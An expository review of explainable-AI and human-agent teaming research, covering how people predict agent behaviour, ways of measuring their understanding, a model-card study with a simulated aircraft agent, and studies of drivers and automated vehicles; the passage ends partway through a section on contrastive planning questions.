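# What People Need to Know to Predict an AI Agent, and How the Need Varies with Technical Expertise

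## Background: mental models of agents and how they are tested

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Examples include a program that plays a video game, a warehouse robot, a self-driving car and a language model that edits a company's code. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Researchers write the policy as π and the situation, or state, as s, so π(s) is the action the agent takes in s. A programmer can write a policy by hand as a list of if-then rules. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error, from numerical rewards that its designers assign to good and bad outcomes.

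People who work beside an agent have to predict π(s), the action it will take in a given state, before it acts. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) bases this need on research on human teams, where partners coordinate well when they can predict each other's actions and adjust their own plans accordingly. Someone who cannot predict an agent has to keep watching it, which is slow and tedious. Wrong predictions also lead people to give the agent jobs it will botch and to do by hand jobs it would have done well.

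One proposed remedy is for agents to explain their decisions and the reasoning behind them, an ability that Langley and colleagues (2017) named "explainable agency" in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*. In their examples, a self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn, a computer-controlled ally blocks a player's path, or a military robot drops a high-priority goal for another one, and the surprised person wants to know why. An explanation may answer that question without helping the person predict what the agent will do next, so researchers have to test prediction separately.

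### Mental models and calibration

People predict what an agent will do using a mental model, a working idea of how the agent behaves and why. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues expect this model to start with the instruction a person receives and to improve with experience and explanations (*Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2018). The model does not have to match the agent's internals to be useful. For example, a driver who has noticed that a car brakes late in low sun can predict its braking without knowing anything about its cameras.

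Calibration is the match between what a person expects of an agent and what it does, including where it fails. It takes more than knowing the agent's average success rate. Suppose a delivery robot completes 80 of 100 runs: all 75 of its runs on dry pavement and 5 of its 25 runs in rain. A dispatcher who knows only the 80 percent figure will expect success every time, and will be wrong on 20 of the 25 wet runs, when it would have made sense to send a person. A colleague who doesn't know the average, but knows that the robot usually fails in rain, will predict success on dry days and failure on wet ones and be right 95 times. The colleague knows the robot's error boundary, the line between the situations it handles and those in which it fails.

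In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated how many questions a partner had answered correctly. The partner was either another person or a language model, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy. Two-thirds of the workers then saw the partner's true score. Their estimates shifted quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even in the last round, they underestimated the partner on its best topics and overestimated it on its worst, especially when the partner was an AI. The models answered questions and did not act in the world, so the result applies to agents only by analogy. Still, many people get less feedback than these sixteen rounds before they start work with a new system.

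### What Q-values leave out

Many game-playing agents learn a Q-value for each action they could take. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward the agent will get if it takes that action now. The simplest policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. In a maze game, for example, an agent might gain points for food and lose points when a ghost catches it. At one junction, its Q-values might be as follows:

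| Action | Q-value | Part from food | Part from ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 12 | +13 | −1 |
| Right | 11 | +20 | −9 |
| Up | 3 | +4 | −1 |

Someone who sees only the Q-values learns that the agent will go left, with right a close second and up far behind, but not why. The last two columns show that right offers more food and more danger. If the ghost moved away and the danger on the right shrank from −9 to −2, the value of right would rise to 18 and the agent would turn right, which no one could predict from the Q-values alone.

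Anderson and colleagues (2019) raise this objection to single Q-values in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They use reward decomposition, which splits each value by type of reward, as the table does, and draw the parts as bars for comparison. The split values still don't show which future events the agent's estimates are based on. A value of 12 could stand for twelve near-certain points or for an even chance of 24. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that an ordinary agent's finished Q-values are not enough to recover the future states behind them. The paper's solution is to record those expected futures while the agent is learning.

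### One decision, the whole policy, and the time to explain

A Q-value applies to one action in one state. Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local, and a description of the whole policy global. Hoffman and colleagues match local explanations to a question a user might have, "What did it just do?", and global ones to another, "How does it work?" A local explanation can be sound, meaning that everything in it is true, but far from complete. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) similarly notes that explanations of individual actions may fail to convey an agent's overall strategy.

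Nobody can review what an agent would do in every possible state, so a global description has to be selective. A common form is the policy summary, a small set of clips of the agent at work. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon et al., 2022) uses a method called HIGHLIGHTS, which selects states where the choice of action has a big effect on the outcome. The maze junction might qualify, because going up loses the agent most of its expected points, but a corridor where every move leads to much the same result would not. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such summaries are meant to give an overview of a policy's strengths and weaknesses, which is close to what a person needs to divide up work, but viewers see little of the agent's routine behaviour.

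Ways of informing people about an agent also differ in timing. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, distinguishes explanation from display transparency. An explanation usually covers a past decision and improves the person's mental model for next time. A transparent display shows what the system is doing now. Familiarisation happens before work starts, when the person reads about the agent or practises with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of familiarising people with an agent.

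Specialists disagree about which of these moments deserves the most effort. The National Academies committee describes one camp that favours live displays, because a partner's mental model goes out of date as the agent keeps learning. Another camp says that people in demanding military work are too busy to study a display, so they have to get the information in training, briefings or a review afterwards. Both arguments seem right for some jobs. A long course of instruction is harder to justify when the agent's policy changes every week, and a pilot in a busy cockpit has no time to read a decision tree.

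### How researchers test understanding

The most direct measure is a prediction test, in which researchers show a person a situation, ask what the agent will do, and check the answer against what it does. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list several versions. A person might predict the agent's next action, pick its overall goal from a list, or say what would have to change for the agent to act differently. Next-action tests are easy to score, but people can sometimes guess the answer, and one correct prediction reveals little about how well they understand an agent that takes thousands of actions. Gyevnar and Towers therefore want every study to include a group that gets no explanation. Hoffman and colleagues would also ask people to rate their confidence and justify each prediction.

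*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its behavior. Four agents were trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life as fast as possible. A hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal using one of four kinds of explanation at a time. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. People were right 53.0 percent of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation during training, and 34.9 percent with a description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps. They were right 28.7 percent of the time with a sentence stating the next action, and 22.5 percent with a heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. The two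 forward-looking explanations did better than the two about a single action, although each person answered only four questions per type and some found the instructions confusing.

Researchers can also ask people to describe, in words or in a diagram, how the agent works. A description can reveal a specific false belief that a wrong prediction would only suggest. But descriptions take a long time to code, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The quality of a person's description also may not match how well they predict or operate a system. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which better diagrams were not associated with better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of how it worked.

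Aviation and other high-risk fields contributed a third measure, situation awareness. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. When people work with an agent, the second level includes understanding what drives its current decisions, and the third includes predicting its future behaviour. In the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a researcher freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screen and asks factual questions. Paleja and colleagues tested the third level with short prediction questions, such as what the agent would do next or what it would do if its inputs changed.

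SAGAT has a good record of detecting the differences that theory predicts. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) brings together 14 systematic reviews of such measures. In one analysis of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the predicted difference 85.5 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. Researchers disagree about whether the freezes disturb the work. Paleja and colleagues thought them so intrusive that they measured awareness and teamwork in separate experiments, but one of the 14 reviews found no harm to performance or workload in any of 11 studies. Asking people to rate their own awareness avoids the interruption, but those ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload more than awareness.

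Employers care most about team performance, such as the score or the time to finish a job, but it is an imprecise measure of people's mental models. A skilled player can earn a team a high score while misunderstanding the agent, and a team can do well with no explanation at all. A poor score is just as hard to interpret, because reading explanations takes attention away from the job.

### Why a well-liked explanation may not help

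Ratings of satisfaction and trust are the easiest measure to collect and probably the most misleading. On the satisfaction scale that Hoffman and colleagues built, people report whether an explanation seems complete, for instance, and whether it lets them judge when to trust the system. Hoffman and colleagues define the scale as a measure of how far people feel that they understand, so someone can agree with every item and still be wrong about the system.

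*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) found that people can be equally satisfied with two explanations but learn more from one of them. The study asked 189 people to choose the best ages for imaginary retirees to start claiming US Social Security. During practice, one group got no explanations, another got empty ones that added no new information, and a third got explanations that reflected how the underlying calculator works. People rated the empty and informative explanations as equally satisfying. On a later test without help, the informative group made smaller errors than the group with empty explanations and earned larger accuracy bonuses than both other groups. It also made smaller errors than the group with no explanations, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Because participants were learning a calculator's logic and the task involved no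 acting agent, the study is stronger evidence about satisfaction ratings than about how people understand agents.

Towers and colleagues found a similar gap with agents. People rated their understanding almost equally for the training video (3.56 out of 5) and the sentence stating the next action (3.50), although the video nearly doubled their accuracy. The reward chart got the lowest ratings but the second-best accuracy. When people were very confident in an answer based on the next-action sentence, they were right 20.8 percent of the time, worse than guessing.

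Part of the cause may be that people accept explanations because they sound plausible. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants compared explanations by how well each helped them understand an agent's next action. Some later admitted that an explanation they had liked did not fit the agent's strategy, but defended it because it could be valid for some other policy. An explanation has to rule out some behavior to improve prediction, so one that would fit any policy does not help a person predict what this agent will do.

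Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to work with a tool they dislike. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting ratings alongside objective scores, partly because comparing the two shows which people are confident but wrong.

### Three kinds of expertise

Studies often divide people into experts and novices without saying what the experts are expert in. AI background means training or experience in artificial intelligence or machine learning. Task expertise is skill at the job that the person and the agent share. Subject-matter knowledge is familiarity with the facts and concepts the job involves. For example, an agent that helps fly an aircraft might explain a detour with the sentence "icing lowers the expected reward of the northern route". A machine-learning engineer will know what "expected reward" means, a meteorologist will know when ice forms, and a pilot will know how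 the detour affects the rest of the flight, but each may not understand the other two points.

The evidence on whether these differences matter needs the same care. Paleja and colleagues compared people with different levels of task expertise, so their results cannot settle what effect a background in AI has. Shymanski and colleagues chose Social Security as their topic because almost nobody in their sample knew about it. They cite earlier work in which people without subject knowledge were especially prone to an illusion of understanding, and in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test.

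Towers and colleagues asked participants about their knowledge of AI and of Ms. Pac-Man, and about their age, gender and education. They concluded that none of these predicted accuracy. Together, though, these factors accounted for about 22 percent of the variation between people, so a modest effect is possible. "Knowledge of Ms. Pac-Man" could also mean either skill at the game or just knowing its rules. People found the reward chart the hardest explanation to use. Towers and colleagues also considered it the most technical, because it requires some idea of what a reward is.

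## An aircraft teammate and the two kinds of knowledge its partners valued

People in the Ms. Pac-Man study only had to work out an agent's goal, but participants in an experiment by Bowers and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had an agent as a partner. Each person flew one of two aircraft on a simulated search mission while the agent flew the other, so a wrong guess about the agent could lose the team points. The 60 participants were split into three equal groups. Before the mission, the documentation group read a six-page model card, a document that describes what an AI system does, how it works and where it is weak. The practice group flew a training round with the agent, and the control group did neither.

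When the researchers later asked what information about the agent had helped, people mostly named how it makes decisions and what it does better and worse than a person. The mission's rules explain why they wanted to know both.

### The mission and the agent's rules

The mission was a two-dimensional computer game modelled on military reconnaissance. The team had four minutes to identify unknown targets, shown as dots on a map, as hostile or neutral. It also had to identify the hostile targets' weapons. An aircraft could identify a target from a safe distance with its long-range sensor, but to identify a weapon it had to fly within the weapon's range, where it could take damage. The person's and the agent's aircraft each started with 10 health points, but the researchers made the agent's more resistant to damage. They reasoned that a real unmanned aircraft would differ from a crewed one,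 and they wanted to give teams a difference between the partners to exploit.

The agent's policy was a short set of hand-written rules. By default, it flew to the nearest valid target, and two settings determined which targets were valid. The search type was either "targets only" or "targets and weapons". The search area was either the whole map or one of its four quadrants. A person could control these settings, the agent's exact destination, or nothing at all, depending on the mode:

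| Control mode | What the person decides | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| Auto | Nothing | Search type, search area and route |
| Priorities | Search type and search area | Route from target to target |
| Override | A point to fly to, or an order to hold position | Only how to carry out the order |

In Auto mode, the agent chose its settings with two formulas that it recalculated periodically. One set the search type by estimating risk from the agent's remaining health and the number of hostile targets nearby. The other set the search area by comparing the number of unknown targets in each quadrant. People could change the mode at any time with a panel of buttons while steering their own aircraft with mouse clicks.

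### Three ways to meet the agent

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that developers release each trained model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its measured performance across different groups of people and conditions. Their suggested sections cover little about how a model reaches a particular decision, and they mention methods for interpreting models only as a possible extra. Bowers and colleagues put much more weight on decisions. Their card described how the agent planned its path, the rules it used to decide, its strengths and weaknesses, and technical details such as its observation space (the facts about the game that it receives as input).

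All three groups flew a training round, but only the practice group had the agent with them. They could watch it and try out commands with nothing at risk. The control group learned in a briefing that the agent would help with the search and how to command it. The documentation group got the same briefing and then read the card.

Everyone then flew four rounds with the agent, on the same four maps. The researchers paused each round three times to ask SAGAT questions, such as where each aircraft was and how much health it had left. After the last round, people rated their workload and their trust in the agent, took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do in given situations, and took part in an interview.

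The 60 participants were students and faculty aged 18 to 39. All had played video games regularly at some point, and 55 reported having played more than five hours a week. They probably learned the controls faster than most new operators would, but as far as the study reports, they had no professional experience of such missions. A trained aircrew might need less help with tactics and more help with the agent.

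### What people found useful

In the interviews, 23 people said it helped to understand how the agent decides, particularly how it plans its path and which targets it goes to first. This let them anticipate its behaviour and step in with a command when it did not suit their plan. For instance, someone who knows the agent flies to the nearest valid target can tell when it is about to turn back for a single dot behind it, and can assign it to another quadrant before it does.

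Thirteen people valued knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses, specifically that it could avoid weapon damage. This helped them divide the work. They sent the agent to identify weapons and used quadrant and waypoint commands to guide it along a more efficient route, since always flying to the nearest target can make the whole trip long.

About the same share of card readers (seven of 20) and people in the other groups (16 of 40) valued knowing how the agent decides, but nine of the card readers valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, compared with four of the other 40. This is probably because the card told its readers about the agent's resistance to damage, while everyone else had to discover it during play. People who never learned about it couldn't report that it was useful, so the total of 13 may understate the value of knowing the agent's strengths and weaknesses.

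These numbers have other limits. At least 24 of the 60 people mentioned neither kind of knowledge. The interviewers also asked card readers about the card itself, but asked the others what they had learned by watching, so the groups answered slightly different questions. Most importantly, the counts record what people said helped them. No group read a card that contained only the decision rules or only the strengths and weaknesses, so the experiment cannot show which of the two improved anyone's predictions or score.

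Opinions about the more technical material depended on the reader. People with experience in AI or machine learning valued knowing that the agent followed fixed rules and knowing what was in its observation space (the inputs it receives). Knowing the inputs can help people predict what an agent will do, because it cannot respond to anything outside them. For example, if the inputs leave out a human partner's planned route, the agent may search the same area as the partner. But most people thought the two formulas behind Auto mode were too complex to be useful during play.

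### The seven-target rule

The formula for choosing a search area shows how a rule can be simple to state and still hard to use. In Auto mode, the agent gives priority to the quadrant with the most unknown targets, but only if that quadrant has at least seven more than the next one. Suppose the map looks like this at three different moments:

| Moment | Northwest | Northeast | Southwest | Southeast | Northwest's lead | Agent's search area |
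|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 | Northwest |
| B | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | Whole map |
| C | 12 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 7 | Northwest |

Between A and B, one of the aircraft identifies a target in the northwest. The lead falls to six, and the next time the agent recalculates, it goes back to searching the whole map. Between B and C, the person identifies a target in the northeast. That raises the lead to seven again, so the agent prioritizes the northwest, although nothing there has changed. A partner who didn't know the rule would have trouble connecting the agent's turn with the target they had just identified on the other side of the map.

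One quiz question asked whether the agent would prioritise a quadrant with six more targets than the others. The correct answer was no, which 30 percent of the control group, 45 percent of the documentation group and 47 percent of the practice group gave. Someone who has correctly noticed that the agent tends to go where there are many targets will still get the question wrong without knowing the exact threshold. Watching the agent rarely reveals that threshold, since a person would have to compare its behaviour at a lead of six and a lead of seven while also flying an aircraft. Eleven of the 20 people in the documentation group also got the question wrong, even though they had read about the agent's rules.

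People could avoid the problem by choosing the quadrant themselves in Priorities mode, and all three groups spent more than 70 percent of their time in that mode, so the formula had little practical value for them. A sentence such as "in Auto mode, the agent searches the whole map unless one quadrant has far more targets than the rest" would probably have been enough for them to decide when to take over. This may be why so many people valued knowing how the agent decides but had no use for its formulas.

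### Who should identify the weapons

The agent's resistance to damage matters because of how the game awarded points. A team earned 10 points for each target it identified and 5 for each weapon. At the end of a round, it earned 70 points for each health point the person's aircraft had left, up to 700. It lost 400 points if the person's aircraft was destroyed and 300 if the agent's was.

If the person flies in to identify a weapon and loses one health point, the team gains 5 points and loses 70, for a net loss of 65. The person would have to identify 14 weapons for each health point lost to break even. If the agent identifies the same weapon and takes the same damage, the team gains 5 points and loses nothing, because the agent's remaining health earns no bonus. The main risk is losing the agent and 300 points, which its tougher aircraft makes less likely. Someone who knows only the scoring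 might hesitate to send a partner into danger, but also knowing that the agent can withstand the damage gives them a good reason to assign it the weapons and keep the targets for themselves.

A team that followed this plan strictly would score about 1,300 points: 600 for identifying every target and 700 for keeping the person's aircraft undamaged. A team could score more by identifying everything early, because it then earned 15 points for every second left on the clock. But the agent could not identify all the weapons alone in four minutes, so the person had to take on some of the dangerous work to earn this bonus.

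This raised the team's score only if it saved enough time. If the person lost four health points and the team finished 30 seconds early, the team would lose 280 points for the damage and gain 450 for the time. If it finished only 10 seconds early, it would gain 150 and end up 130 points worse off. The fastest finish in the study left 84 seconds on the clock, worth 1,260 points, and top players earned large bonuses for both time and health. But many people lost more points from damage than they gained from finishing early.

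### Strategies changed more than scores

People who had read the card or practised with the agent were more likely than the control group to set it to identify weapons (p = 0.021) and less likely to set it to identify targets (p = 0.0007). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike, and Bowers and colleagues counted values below 0.05 as statistically significant. The groups differed most in the first two rounds. By the last two, the control group had also started using the agent to identify weapons. Introducing people to the agent seems to have helped them reach a sensible division of work sooner, although many would have found it by themselves.

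The card and the practice round led people to control the agent differently. The documentation group used Override mode more than the other groups (p = 0.031) and Auto mode less (p = 0.025). The practice group used Auto mode more, especially in the first two rounds (p = 0.014). Eight people in the practice group called Auto mode effective, compared with two in the other groups combined. Six people in those other groups said they had avoided it because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once the rounds counted. The practice round let people find out what the mode did before then.

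These differences did not produce clearly better scores or predictions:

| Measure | Documentation | Practice | Control | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 | No |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 140 | 253 | 236 | No (p = 0.184) |
| Quiz score out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 | No (p = 0.37) |
| Correct: distant cluster or nearby single target? | 60% | 47% | 45% | Not tested separately |
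| Correct: will it detour on the way to a quadrant? | 80% | 90% | 75% | Not tested separately |
| Correct: will it favour a quadrant with six more targets? | 45% | 47% | 30% | Not tested separately |

The groups' average scores were within 20 points of each other. Scores varied least in the documentation group, and Bowers and colleagues attribute this to how its members divided the risk. Many left all the weapons to the agent, so they finished near 1,300 points and gave up the time bonus. The researchers conclude that reading the card led people to the good strategy fastest but also made them stick to it too rigidly. This explanation fits the scoring rules, but the difference in spread was not statistically significant, and the documentation group had the highest average score in the last round. The claim that the card held people back is a reasonable guess, but another experiment is needed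 to test it.

The quiz results are weaker than they look. The first question offered two answers and the other two were worded as yes-or-no questions, so guessing would average about 1.5 out of 3. The control group scored exactly that after four rounds with the agent. The other two groups did slightly better, but a three-question quiz with about 20 people in each group can detect only large differences. Eight of the card readers missed the question about a distant cluster and a nearby target, which tests knowledge of the agent's most basic rule.

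Eight card readers repeatedly explained the agent's actions by its internal processes, compared with four people in the other groups. Fifteen people in the practice group described it mainly by what they had seen it do. Four people in the control group treated it as a black box, compared with one in each of the other groups. Yet the card readers and the practice group had almost identical quiz scores. Being able to describe how the agent worked did not guarantee better predictions, as Hoffman and colleagues had warned about such descriptions in general.

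The practice group reported significantly more effort (p = 0.016) and frustration (p = 0.027) than the others, although the researchers had expected an introduction to make the mission feel easier. Its overall workload was not significantly higher. Across all groups, participants who took more damage, finished early, or identified more weapons than the agent did tended to report more frustration. The practice group's extra frustration may have come from taking more risks and had little to do with the training itself. Situation awareness was similar in all three groups.

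Individual habits also varied widely within groups. Some people gave the agent no commands in four rounds. Seven others constantly directed it from waypoint to waypoint and neglected their own aircraft. They often took heavy damage or failed the round. Overall, though, how closely people controlled the agent had no significant effect on the score.

The study included more than a dozen statistical tests, so one or two p-values could fall below 0.05 by chance. The result least likely to be due to chance is that people who had met the agent beforehand used it less for targets. The smaller differences in the use of Auto and Override modes are less certain.

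### Experience with AI did not reliably help

Before the study, participants reported any experience they had with AI or machine learning. Bowers and colleagues expected experienced people to do better on the quiz. In the control group they did, but among people who had read the card or practised with the agent, the result was the reverse:

| Average quiz score out of 3 | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
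|---|---|---|
| Documentation and practice groups | 1.45 | 2.11 |
| Control group | 1.69 | 1.14 |

The researchers suggest that people with AI experience made assumptions about how rule-based agents behave, and that some of these were wrong for this agent. For example, an engineer might assume that a search agent would fly to a distant cluster because the trip would reach more targets, but this agent flies to the nearest. Some people without AI experience also had a misconception, that all machine-learning systems keep learning while in use. Someone who believed this might correct the agent several times and expect it to change, even though its rules are fixed.

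Mistaken assumptions could explain the lower scores in the first row but not the results in the second. If AI experience gave people mistaken assumptions, it should have lowered scores at least as much in the control group, where nobody had a card or a practice round to correct them. General knowledge of AI may be more useful than no information, but may also make people less attentive to information about a specific agent. The experiment was not designed to test this.

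The evidence for any effect is thin, and Bowers and colleagues describe the trend as weak. They report a p-value of 0.11 with the control group's scores and none for the gap between 1.45 and 2.11. The control group's averages fit a split of 13 people with AI experience and 7 without. Those seven gave 8 correct answers in total, and four more would have closed the gap between the two groups. This study can't establish the idea, but it deserves a proper test because a separate comparison of how people with and without AI training judged three robots also found misreadings among those with training.

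People's preferences are clearer, since those with AI experience asked for more technical information about the agent. Bowers and colleagues suggest that future work could adjust the level of detail to the reader. This would probably make the card more popular, but there is no evidence in the quiz results that the extra detail would help experienced readers predict the agent.

### Reading compared with practice

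Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured practice and free exploration. They did not test this combination, but other studies give some idea of what people miss when they only read or only practice.

Written information can take time to become useful. Eight of the 20 card readers said they needed one or two rounds before they could apply what they had read. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) found a more worrying delay. Eighty online participants had to place food and a generator in a storm-damaged city, with suggestions from two AI agents that were each right half the time. For half the participants, the agents processed information about flooding and no-go areas differently, so their maps conflicted. The researchers told 20 of these 40 people about the inconsistency beforehand and left the other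 20 to work it out.

The 20 people who knew about the inconsistency worked faster and reported less effort, but on average they made worse decisions than the 20 who did not (p < 0.01). The informed group improved significantly over the 12 tasks, while the uninformed group's improvement was not significant. Narayanan and Feigh think that the instructions gave the informed group an early "illusion of understanding", and that the uninformed group noticed the conflicting maps and checked more carefully. Consistent with this, the informed group opened fewer sources of information. A warning about an agent's errors may therefore reduce the checking it should encourage, at least for the first few tasks.

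A different weakness of practice is that people mostly see ordinary situations. Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead. Thirty-seven drivers completed six knowledge tests over about six months. Each test had 20 true-or-false questions and three situations in which drivers described what the car would do.

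Average scores rose only from 69 to 75 percent, which was not a statistically significant increase, while confidence rose from 71 to 84 percent. The drivers initially scored near 90 percent on questions about what the system does, but even after six months they averaged just 66 percent on questions about its limitations. The most worrying group was 12 drivers who averaged 67 percent but were about 90 percent confident in their answers. Their scores had fallen slightly since the first test.

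Carney and colleagues also compared these owners with drivers from an earlier experiment who had received extensive training. The trained drivers knew more than the owners did after six months. In a simulator, they also reacted faster when the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a slow motorcycle that the cruise control failed to detect. On two other hazards, the groups did not differ significantly. The earlier experiment formed its groups by screening as well as training, so some of the trained drivers' advantage may have predated the training. Still, many owners were unsure where the system fails even after six months, which is far longer than one practice round. *Longer-term exposure vs training* (2022), the journal version of the study, recommends that training concentrate on these limitations.

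*The impact of a priori information on drivers' mental models* (2024), a study of automated driving, found that giving drivers complete information about the system beforehand helped them decide when to rely on it but had no effect on how quickly or how well they took over the controls. Drivers can learn from a written introduction that they may need to take over, but they seem less able to learn the skill of doing so that way.

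The way people practise also matters. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people worked with an AI partner much more robustly when they had early guidance on how to use its help than when they learned at their own pace. Teams with early guidance also tended to score higher. This supports Bowers and colleagues' recommendation that practice be structured, although their own practice group was free to try whatever it liked. For the aircraft, a structured round could include a quadrant with a lead of six targets and then one with a lead of seven, so that people would see the threshold take effect. A review after each round could serve a similar purpose.

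### Model cards for more complex agents

The card in this experiment could describe the agent's whole policy because the policy consisted of a few rules. Developers of an agent that learned its policy from data usually have no such list of rules. They can describe its goal, its inputs, how they trained it and how it behaved in tests, but a reader cannot apply these descriptions step by step, as they can the seven-target rule. It is an open question whether six pages about a learned agent would help people as much.

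Most published model cards don't attempt it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and found that 67 percent of the models had a card. The median card was about 238 words long. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards from the same site. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, but over 80 percent omitted interpretability, meaning how a person could understand the model's decisions. Only about 60 percent listed unsuitable uses for the model.

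The intended audience of model cards may explain some of this. Puhlfürß (2025) notes in *Model Cards Revisited* that the readers are often developers, and that the cards concentrate on capability and reliability while neglecting explainability. A developer can use a benchmark score to choose between models, but a person sharing a mission with an agent needs to know how its abilities compare with their own, as when the agent can survive a weapon that would badly damage their aircraft. In interviews reported in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), corporate AI governance staff asked for "agent cards" that would list an agent's abilities, expected behaviour and level of autonomy.

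## Questions people ask of automated vehicles, planners and teammates

Bowers and colleagues interviewed their participants after the mission to learn what they valued. Researchers can also let people question an agent and see what they ask, as Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) did with automated vehicles in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* They collected questions in one study and tested in another whether answers helped.

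In the first study, 17 licensed drivers watched six 30-second clips filmed through a car's windscreen. Two clips showed uneventful drives, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. The researchers told participants that they were passengers in a fully autonomous vehicle and could not take over, although the clips came from an archive of ordinary human driving. After each clip, participants could type questions to the car. A hidden researcher answered from expert notes on the clip or said that the information was not available.

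Participants asked more than 300 questions, which the researchers sorted into five groups:

| What the question was about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The car's surroundings and condition | 15.5% | "Was the light green when you turned?" |
| What happened and what caused it | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Challenges to the car's decisions | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
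| Damage, repair and what to do next | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "Can you normally see what the road signs say?" |

Less than a quarter of the questions fall in the last row, which covers what the aircraft partners had valued. Most of the others were about the event on the screen, partly because four of the six clips showed a crash or a near-crash. The camera also faced forwards, so people had to ask about things that a real passenger would feel or could turn round to see, such as whether another car had hit them. They had few or no questions after the uneventful drives.

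### Questions that explanation methods miss

Some of these questions are easy to answer. The navigation system stores the speed limit, and some experimental displays already show passengers which objects the car has detected. Other questions are harder because a self-driving car has separate systems for perceiving the road, deciding what to do and controlling the vehicle. Most explanation methods account for a single model's output. They might show which part of a camera image led the model to detect a pedestrian, but a passenger who asks whether rain affected the braking needs information from several systems. The participants did not know that these systems were separate and treated the car as one driver.

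Many questions about the aftermath had little to do with any model's output, so explaining why the car turned left, for example, would not answer them. People asked how the car would get out of the snow, whether it had recorded the other vehicle's licence number and whether they should call for help.

A short answer can also mislead. Whether the light is good enough for an automated car to see depends on the sensor. Scattered sunlight can interfere with lidar, which senses the surroundings with lasers, while radar works in any light. Someone who asks about the light and hears only "yes" may think the car sees as a person does. Molaei and colleagues want the answer to explain which sensors the light affects. A passenger could use that explanation again on a later drive at sunset, whereas "yes" would apply only to the clip they had just watched.

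### Surprise, and why the agent did this and not that

The lack of questions after quiet drives fits an argument in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) that people want an explanation when someone's behaviour departs from their mental model of that person. The behaviour can be surprising without being wrong, as when a toddler makes the best possible chess move. The explanation closes the gap between what the observer expected and what they saw. As the mental model improves, people are surprised less often and so ask fewer questions. They also ask fewer questions of those they trust. Sreedharan and colleagues base this argument on how humans treat each other and offer no experiment to support it.

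People surprised by an agent often have an alternative in mind. In a contrastive question, they ask why the agent did one thing and not another. Participants in the driving study seldom used the words "why not", but many of their challenges implied a comparison. For example, asking why the car advanced with another car in front implies that it should have waited.

One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane. The hidden researcher replied that it was avoiding the vehicle behind, which explained why the car left its lane but not why it chose the centre. Four questions later, the participant asked whether the car could have moved right instead, and learned that another car was approaching there. This answer is probably more useful for prediction because it gives the reason the car did not move right. A passenger who knows that reason can guess that the car might move right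 when that lane is clear, although the study did not test whether people guess correctly.

Some planning software can calculate the answer to a contrastive question exactly. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, give the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, so no plan can include both. The software looks for two kinds of set:

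- A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan can achieve whatever remains after removing any one of them. Here it is {dinner, match}.
- A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the parent could give up to make the rest possible, with no goal in it given up needlessly. Here there are two, {dinner} and {match}.

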